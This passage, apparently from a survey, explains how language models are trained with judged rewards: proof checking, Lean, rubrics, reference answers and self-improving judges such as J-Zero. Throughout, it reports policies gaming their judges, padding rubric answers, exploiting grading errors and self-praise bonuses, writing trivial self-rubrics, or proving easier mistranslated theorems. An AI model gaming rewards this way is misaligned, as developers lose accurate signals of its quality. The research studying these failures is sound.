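The system searched until one proof had received 16 perfect scores, eight from each of two of its models. Measured against the outside jury's grades on 300 test proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the flawed proofs and 18.7% of the correct ones, a J of 0.18. The original model, judging alone, had a J of 0.46 but accepted 31.6% of the flawed proofs. The stricter rule suits a search because rejecting a correct proof only delays the search, while accepting a flawed one ends it. The rule would work less well as a training reward, since many groups of answers would contain no accepted proof and give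 the policy nothing to learn from.

Even 16 perfect scores didn't guarantee a correct proof. Of the 25 proofs that passed, the jury gave 23 full marks, one a 6, and one a 0 because a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong.

### Proofs that a program can check

A *proof assistant* such as Lean avoids most of this judgement. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language where every step has exactly one meaning. A program then checks that each step follows, and rejects fluent but invalid arguments. It can also give feedback on parts of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for individual steps.

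Formal checking helped AI systems reach medal level before models could do so in ordinary language. Moshkov and colleagues recount that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and its geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together scored one point below the gold-medal cutoff at the 2024 IMO. Naik and colleagues note that the best models have since settled challenging open problems.

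Lean can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone translating a theorem accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it. A policy that translates its own theorems could earn rewards by translating them into easier ones and proving those. To prevent this, people can write and check the formal statements before training starts.

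Software verification has the same weakness, since a program can satisfy a specification that leaves out something important. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model on rewards from a program verifier, but added an integrity audit that could override the verifier. The model's score on unseen tasks in DafnyBench, a test of verified programming, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, and warned that a rising reward didn't necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

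Formal checking is not yet practical for much of mathematics. Lean's libraries don't cover many areas of current research, and translating a long proof into a formal language can take experts months or years.

### Pseudo-formal proofs

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a compromise in which a language model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results that module relies on are correct. A final step filters out objections that aren't serious. The process can be run several times, in which case a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

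In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in $S$ had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second. The two statements were far apart in the original solution, but the module put them side by side, and the judge found the mistake.

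The researchers compared the method with an ordinary judge on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. A single run of the method found 66% of the errors, and the ordinary judge found 54%. About three quarters of the objections each raised were correct. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the method again did better, but it still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

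The rewriting step can introduce or remove mistakes. The researchers added a check for this, but the same kind of model performs it. Each module still needs a judge, so the method can't guarantee that a proof is correct the way Lean can. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in this format from the start, which would avoid the rewriting step, but they haven't tested this or used the method's verdicts as a training reward.

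## Rubrics, reference answers and other ways to narrow the judgement

A marking scheme makes a proof easier to grade because it replaces one large question with several small ones. Developers now do the same for medical advice, explanations and essays. They ask a judge whether an answer mentions a specific risk, or whether it reaches the same conclusion as an expert's answer, instead of asking how good it is.

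### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* is a list of separate criteria for scoring an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

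A judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Write $c_j$ for the verdict on criterion $j$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $w_j$ for its weight. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Its rubric has two essential criteria (the right conclusion and an explanation based on polarity), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that met every criterion except the right conclusion would score 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. An answer that met only the two essential criteria and avoided the pitfall would score 0.55. The formula doesn't require the right conclusion, though a wrong answer would probably fail some of the other criteria too.

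Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. This left the weighting of the criteria to the judge and gave the best results overall.

### Evidence that rubric rewards work

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote grading criteria for. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

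| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

In the main experiments, training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on one overall score. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, and HealthBench is a set of rubrics, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to suit this judge and this format. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, was smaller, at up to 7%, but it is harder to explain that way.

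### When the complete answer beats the better one

Suppose a city could make its buses free for $20 million a year. A model is asked for a recommendation and given a survey of drivers, in which 70% said they avoid the bus because it doesn't come often enough and 5% mentioned the fare.

Answer A recommends free buses. It says the city can afford $20 million, poorer residents would benefit, and traffic and pollution would fall because more people would take the bus. It addresses the worry about crowding by suggesting more buses, and says passenger numbers rose by a third when another city dropped its fares.

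Answer B recommends keeping the fare and spending the $20 million on more frequent buses. It cites the survey to argue that free buses would take few cars off the road, because most drivers avoid the bus for reasons other than the fare.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the cost | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses traffic | 2 | Yes | Yes |
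| Discusses poorer residents | 2 | Yes | No |
| Answers an objection | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives an example from elsewhere | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.58** |

The judge has made no mistake, but A is the weaker argument. It leaves out the survey, the cost of the extra buses, and the possibility that the other city's new passengers used to walk. B leaves out poorer residents, which is a real gap, but its evidence supports its conclusion.

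A developer could add the criterion "the evidence supports the recommendation". This criterion would need a weight of more than 5 for B to win, compared with a combined weight of 12 for the other six. The judge would also have to decide whether the argument is convincing, which the rubric was meant to avoid.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with gpt-oss-120b applying the rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

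On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in such rubrics was for things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing these is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

The researchers didn't test whether changing this balance would fix the problem, and the judges without rubrics were still language models. But these judges usually prefer longer answers, and that preference would have helped the trained model. The trained model's HealthBench score rose throughout training, so a gain on HealthBench, including the one Gunjal and colleagues reported, doesn't rule out a decline in overall quality.

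Rubrics don't always lead to padding. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, using about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became a third shorter. The gain is small, and the researchers also used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model. A rubric can probably cover more of what matters when the prompt states most of its requirements.

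### Who writes the criteria?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters who writes a rubric. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. People wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Judge models then tried to choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one.

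| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Writing more criteria didn't solve the problem, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it generated 32 rubrics per question instead of four.

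The difference was much smaller in the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, where human rubrics led to a score of 34.8% and model-written ones to 32.0%, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and ordinary questions may contain fewer traps. When a model saw a reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, which suggests people's main advantage was knowing what a good answer contained.

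Agreement between models is weak evidence that their criteria are right. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, rubrics from three models gave broadly similar scores, but a version that people had revised was stricter. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores from model-written and human-written rubrics correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55.

### How much should each criterion count?

Changing the weights made little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. But average scores can hide cases where one requirement should decide the outcome.

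Judges that weight the criteria themselves can also get the priorities wrong. One request in *RubricBench* required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. Another request required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria.

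Zhang and colleagues suggest separating binding requirements from desirable ones. In the boric acid example, a developer could give no reward for the wrong conclusion. This works when people agree on what is essential, but in the bus example they may not. A reader who cares most about poverty could reasonably treat B's omission as disqualifying.

### Does the answer meet each criterion?

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often policies exploit a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge,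 the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different point. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, but wouldn't help with the others.

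A judge's general biases can affect rubric scores too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus to the rubric score when a response contained an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. Training without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

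Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. Random omission alone seems unlikely to stop padding if nearly every criterion rewards extra content. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

### Consistent judgements can miss what matters

Judges can usually apply a narrow criterion more consistently than a broad one, but a narrow criterion may be less relevant to what makes an answer good. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges with human raters on 31 criteria. After a correction for general leniency or harshness, the judges were at most 5 percentage points below the human benchmark on 27 criteria. They fell further below it on the other four, which were how informative, diverse, factual or engaging a text was.

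Human graders show a similar pattern. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three readers gave to six student essays and 24 model-written essays in Korean, using 16 criteria. The models' essays scored 18 points higher out of 100, and 45% of that lead came from spelling conventions and suitable register. The students' essays had the highest or joint-highest scores for creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. The sample is small, but the results show how a rubric can favour text that does well on the criteria that are easiest to grade.

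### When the same model writes and applies the rubric

A model that assumes an interest rate in its answer may also write a rubric that allows the assumption, and then mark the calculation correct. Writing a rubric doesn't help if the model misunderstands the question the same way each time.

Even with objective criteria written by others, judges can be too generous to their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned unit tests into criteria and asked 12 models whether programs would pass. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when judging its own program as when judging an unrelated model's. It judged 97% of tests correctly overall, so these mistakes were rare. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5 missing the same bug when writing the program and again when judging it, rather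 than from favouritism.

Judges favoured their own answers less when they graded with rubrics than when they compared two answers directly. On HealthBench, five of the 12 judges were less generous to their own answers than to those of unrelated models. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked about all of them together.

Letting the policy write the rubric also gives it a new way to raise its reward. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write a rubric before its answer, warns that the model could choose a few trivial criteria, so the method also scores the answer on a separate reference rubric. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) keeps a criterion only if its verdicts vary between answers and correlate with an outcome signal. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) revises or discards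 rubrics that don't reproduce a known preference between two answers, but describes this as only a weak safeguard. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy writes its own rubrics but bases them on outside evidence. All four methods need some information that the model didn't produce.

### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer turns judging into comparison, which is often easier. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this on 1,200 model answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. People had marked each answer correct or incorrect. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with these people, measured by kappa, when it chose the more correct of two answers.

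| Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Using its own answer as a reference improved GPT-4o's judging when the answer was right and worsened it when the answer was wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern, which also limits how much it helps to make a judge answer first. A reliable reference matters most on questions the judge can't answer. When judges scored one answer at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with its own (0.63 against 0.52). When they compared two answers, GPT-4o did better (0.64 against 0.56).

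A reference answer can come from a model, but it has to be right. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its verified answers produced about as much agreement as human ones (0.61 against 0.69, a difference within the noise). Deliberately wrong references reduced agreement to 0.21, well below the 0.46 with no reference. This is a practical risk, because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references they checked in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One contained a sign error and gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that relied on it would have rejected the right answer.

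Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. This protects against some bad references, but it could also lead a judge to ignore a correct reference that contradicts something false it learned in training.

### Good answers that don't match

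A correct reference can still cause errors if it shows only one of several good answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper recommends trusting a match with the reference but looking up independent facts when an answer doesn't match.

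A policy can learn to avoid such rejections by giving the kind of answer the reference contains. This does little harm if the alternatives differ only in wording, but it could narrow the range of arguments the policy makes. In the bus example, a reference essay in favour of free buses would count against B however good B's reasoning was. Looking up facts wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two answers, which is about what to do with the money.

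### Selecting answers by requirements met

A list of requirements can also guide a search for better solutions without training the model. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one agent break a request into yes-or-no requirements and another write four solutions. A judge marked which requirements each solution met and explained what was missing. The system kept the better half of the solutions, revised them using the judge's comments, and repeated this for three rounds.

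On DevAI, a set of 55 software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% before the revisions to 61.9% after them. However, the number of projects that met every requirement fell from two (3.6%) to one (1.8%). That change is too small to show a decline, but the revisions didn't produce more finished projects.

Averages hide this problem. If a system meets each of a project's seven requirements 62% of the time, independently, it will meet all seven only about 3.5% of the time. Similarly, an argument with six sound steps still fails if the seventh does.

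On BigGen, a test that includes reasoning and planning, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. The judge agent gave these scores itself, so we can't tell from them whether the answers improved or only came to suit the judge better. The judge was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4.1 nano that wrote the answers, so any improvement may have come partly from GPT-4o's ability, passed on through its comments.

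### Mixing judged and checkable rewards

A developer can use checkable rewards for questions with known answers and rubrics for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which this mixture worked better than either kind of reward alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise bad reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

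When both rewards apply to the same answer, some ways of combining them can give a wrong answer the same score as a right one. If each counts for half, a wrong answer with a perfect rubric score and a right answer with a rubric score of zero both get 0.5. If the developer multiplies the two scores instead, both answers get zero. Giving right answers a guaranteed minimum would avoid this, while still letting the judge rank them.

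Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, divide the work differently. A critic model reads an answer and names one criterion that the answer probably fails, such as a doubtful date in a biography. An external tool then checks that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the policy does. An answer $a$ should therefore score well only if it passes its hardest test,

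$$\min_c R(a,c)$$

where $R(a,c)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike an average, this doesn't let a long list of easy points make up for a serious mistake.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, using a tool that checked facts against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. Their method needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. The same tool provided the training signal and the final score, so any errors it made affected both.

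The critic doesn't have to be right every time, because the tool's result can override it. For the bus question, a critic could point out that A's new passengers may previously have walked, but no tool could determine how much that weakens the argument.

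## Letting the judge improve along with the model

In most of the experiments so far, the judge stayed the same while the policy changed. A fixed judge eventually limits training, even if it is good and the policy never learns to exploit it.

### Why a fixed judge sets a ceiling

Suppose a judge's scores reflect whether an essay answers the question and whether it offers evidence, but not whether the evidence is typical. At first the model's essays differ on the first two points, so the scores are useful. After some training, nearly every essay does both, so the judge gives them all about the same score, even though some use more typical evidence than others.

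Under GRPO, the policy learns little from scores like these, because the remaining differences between them are mostly due to chance. J is then close to zero on the policy's current answers, even if it is still high on its answers from the start of training.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge therefore limits how far a model can improve itself. A judge can train a policy to write better essays than the judge could write, provided it recognises them as better, but it can't reward differences in quality that it doesn't detect.

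Training the judge on the model's latest answers could let the model improve further, because those answers contain the differences the judge now needs to detect. DeepSeek did this for proofs, with experts available for unclear cases. It is harder to see how this could work without experts.

### Where new information could come from

If one model writes the answers, judges them and labels the judge's training data, it seems the labels can't add information the model doesn't already have. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes the stagnation of self-improving systems to this lack of new information, and argues that they need to keep adding information they can learn from, partly by actively searching for it.

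The best reply is that a model may know more than a single judgement reveals. It can judge an answer many times and average the results, or split a hard question into parts and work on each separately. If this slower method gives better verdicts, the judge can learn to reach them in one step, then apply the slower method again to improve further. The new information comes from the extra computation. However, this works only if the slower method is better, and the next judge will learn from any mistakes in its verdicts.

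### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model's judging changed only as a side effect of learning to answer. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each request and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the same model acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its judgements and choosing the more accurate one. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on both its preferred answers and its preferred judgements.

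After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. A version without the judge training reached 35.5%.

But the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed a bias. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. By then its choices carried almost no information about the answer and mainly trained the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good answer from a better one.

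### Rewarding consistent verdicts

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the judge for agreeing with itself. Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each request and compared every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won, adjusted for length. The win rates also determined a ranking of the four answers, and each judgement earned +1 if it agreed with that ranking and −1 if it didn't.

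The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% when the researchers removed the reward used to train the judge. So training the judge accounted for most of the gain on this test.

By the end, the judge's verdicts agreed with its own ranking about 80% of the time, which Ou and colleagues take as a sign that the verdicts were reliable. However, a judge that always chose the more confident answer would agree with its own ranking every time. The reward can teach the judge to make fewer random errors, but it reinforces systematic ones. For example, when the researchers stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge came to prefer whichever answer was second. They could prevent this because they knew about the bias in advance.

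*CoVerRL* (2026) calls the same problem in majority voting the "consensus trap". In mathematics, training the model to verify answers as well as produce them improved results by 4% to 6% over other methods that train without correct answers.

### Learning to judge from known answers

A more direct way to add information is to train the judge on questions with known answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and used a program to mark the solutions. Each model then judged equal numbers of its own right and wrong solutions, and was rewarded for correct verdicts but not for solving the problems.

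The researchers compared this with ordinary training on correct answers. To measure judging, they used solutions written by another model.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
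| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only as judges solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions, which for the 7B model were about a quarter of the length. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge makes a model better at answering, but not the reverse. However, the 7B model's judging improved by almost the same amount with either kind of training.

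This method avoids the circularity because the labels come from an answer key. But all these tests were in mathematics, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that reasoning skills learned from mathematics and code don't carry over well to conceptual arguments.

### Using a hint to make a better answer

Another approach needs no judge because it produces two answers in a way that should make one better than the other. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with hints. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second model answers the question with and without the hint, then trains with DPO to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint.

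The proposer earns a reward when its hint makes the second model's original answer less probable. If that answer has $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the question is $q$ and the hint is $h$, the main part of the reward is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

where $a_{<t}$ means the tokens before $a_t$. A large $\delta$ shows that the hint would have changed the answer a lot, but not that the change would have been an improvement. A misleading hint could score just as well. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that the hinted answers are usually better.

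The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average score across chat, instruction-following and mathematics tests rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama model gained 3.7 points and the Qwen model lost half a point.

### One round of J-Zero

J-Zero also uses answers that should differ in quality, but it uses them to train a judge. It has three parts. The *challenger* writes tasks, the *solver* answers them and is the policy that the researchers want to improve, and the *judge* is a reward model that scores the answers. The challenger and solver start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model. A round goes as follows:

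1. The challenger writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, minus a penalty for repetitive tasks. If the answers to a task average 0.3 and the penalty is 0.05, the reward is 0.65. GRPO then trains the challenger to write tasks on which the solver scores badly.
2. The new challenger writes a larger set of tasks. The researchers keep the ones where the judge's scores vary most between answers.
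3. GRPO trains the solver on these tasks, with the judge's score as the reward.
4. The judge trains on new pairs of answers to tasks that the solver hasn't trained on.

Half of the pairs in step 4 are *role-asymmetry pairs*. The solver and the challenger both answer the task, and the method labels the solver's answer as better, because only the solver has trained to answer well.

The other half are *subtask-amplification pairs*. The challenger splits the task into three to five simpler ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The method labels this combined answer as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Role-asymmetry pairs can only teach the judge to recognise answers worse than the solver's usual ones. The combined answers are meant to raise the limit on improvement by giving the judge examples of better ones. The idea comes from *iterated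 amplification*, a 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei for training a strong model using many calls to a weaker one.

If $s(x,y)$ is the judge's raw score for answer $y$ to task $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers labelled better and worse, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\right)$$

The labels never depend on the judge's scores, so the judge can't simply confirm its own preferences, as the meta-judge did.

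### Did training the judge raise the ceiling?

Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero on 11 checkable benchmarks and three uncheckable ones. They compared it with G-Zero and with R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards the majority answer. The table shows average scores for the smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Method | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
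| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Averaged over both model sizes, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 4.2 points on checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on uncheckable ones. With the 4B model, J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two.

The version with a fixed judge is the best test of the ceiling argument. It kept pace with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on checkable benchmarks and 4.4 points lower on uncheckable ones. This is good evidence that updating the judge helps. The effect also appeared with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge.

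It is less clear that a ceiling is the right explanation. The solver may have learned to exploit the fixed judge, which would also make its scores level off, and updating the judge may have removed the weaknesses the solver was exploiting. The results with the 3B judge also don't fit a simple ceiling. A weaker judge should then mean a lower ceiling, but the score on the uncheckable benchmarks was higher with the fixed 3B judge (19.6) than with the fixed 8B one (16.4).

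The judge also improved. On RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so the judge became less biased toward polished style.

### Is the combined answer really better?

The labels in J-Zero are assumptions about which answer is better. J-Zero checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in each pair, but didn't use Claude's verdicts for training.

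Opus preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks, which neither model answered well.

In the first round, when the solver couldn't yet answer the subtasks reliably, Opus preferred the combined answers to the single-attempt answers only 21.1% of the time. The combined answers won less than half the comparisons in each of the first three rounds, more than half from the fourth round on, and later about 70% to 80%.

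So in the first round, only about 55% of the judge's training labels agreed with Opus, if ties were equally common in both kinds of pair. The formula for training the judge makes this worse. If the judge correctly scores one answer two points above another, a wrong label on that pair pushes the judge about seven times as hard as a correct label would. Each round included only eight training steps for the judge, which probably limited the damage. Waiting until the fourth round to introduce these pairs might work better, but the researchers don't report trying it.

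Even in later rounds, splitting a task helps only if the parts can be solved separately. In one example, the challenger split a character sketch into five subtasks, including the character's appearance, backstory, and "tone and style". Tone affects every sentence, so it is hard to handle as a separate subtask. Splitting an argument can also fail. The proof about circles in the section on proofs failed because it never showed that a shortest curve exists. If the challenger overlooked this step when splitting the task, the combined answer would have the same gap.

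### How much did the starting judge already know?

The "Zero" in the name means that the loop uses no outside data once it starts. But its judge starts as an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained this family on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million in public datasets.

Some of this data came from public datasets that already had human labels. In the first stage, which gathered about one million pairs, annotators checked some of the pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled the rest, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the second stage, language models and reward models filtered and labelled the remaining data without further human work.

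J-Zero adds very little to the judge's original training data, about 5,000 new pairs in ten rounds (64 pairs per step, eight steps per round). With a judge trained only on the original data and never updated, the 4B model still improved by 7.8 points on checkable benchmarks and 6.8 on uncheckable ones, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 when the judge was updated.

The starting policies also had no post-training, so any reasonable post-training might have produced some of the improvement. J-Zero improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, by only 1.9 points on checkable benchmarks and 0.4 on uncheckable ones.

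Other language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the benchmarks without checkable answers, so those gains should be read with the usual caution about model-judged win rates. About two thirds of the 4B model's gain on these benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2.0 alone. The results on checkable benchmarks are harder to explain by a judge's preferences. The 4B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9% to 70.9%, even though the challenger's instructions were mostly for writing, advice and explanation.

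### Changing the verifier without retraining

A judge can also improve while every model's weights stay fixed. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called UCoE. Its judge, or verifier, is a program that contains a list of criteria, which a language model applies, and a rule for combining their scores. The *harness* is everything around the answering model that affects how it works, here mainly a memory of useful procedures.

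To choose a verifier, the researchers take an existing answer and damage one property, for example by deleting required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. The original should be better than the damaged copy in that respect. Each kind of damage gives one family of pairs, and UCoE picks the verifier with the highest score on its weakest family. Suppose one verifier rates the original higher 95%, 90% and 55% of the time on three families, and another does so 80%, 78% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but UCoE chooses the second because the first can hardly detect the third kind of damage.

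For each new task, the model writes a draft, the verifier identifies its weakest point, and the model makes one repair. If the verifier scores the repaired answer clearly higher, the system returns that answer and may save the procedure for later tasks. At set intervals, a language model proposes new verifiers based on the criteria that often caused trouble. A new verifier replaces the old one only if it does better on the damaged pairs.

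When Qwen3-8B used UCoE, a larger model preferred its answers to ordinary ones 59.0% of the time on six open-ended benchmarks (50% would mean no difference). The average score on three benchmarks with checkable answers rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. On the one benchmark where the researchers tested each part separately, the full method reached 58.3%, compared with 56.6% for a version that never changed its verifier. Most of the benefit therefore came from repairing the draft, and the evidence for evolving the verifier is weak.

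Damaging a good answer is probably a safer way to create a pair of answers whose ranking is known than trying to improve one, since deleting a key premise is easier than finding a missing one. But this tests the verifier only on flaws that somebody thought to introduce. Xu and colleagues also warn that a verifier's mistake can spread, because the same verifier diagnoses the draft, accepts the repair and selects what to store.

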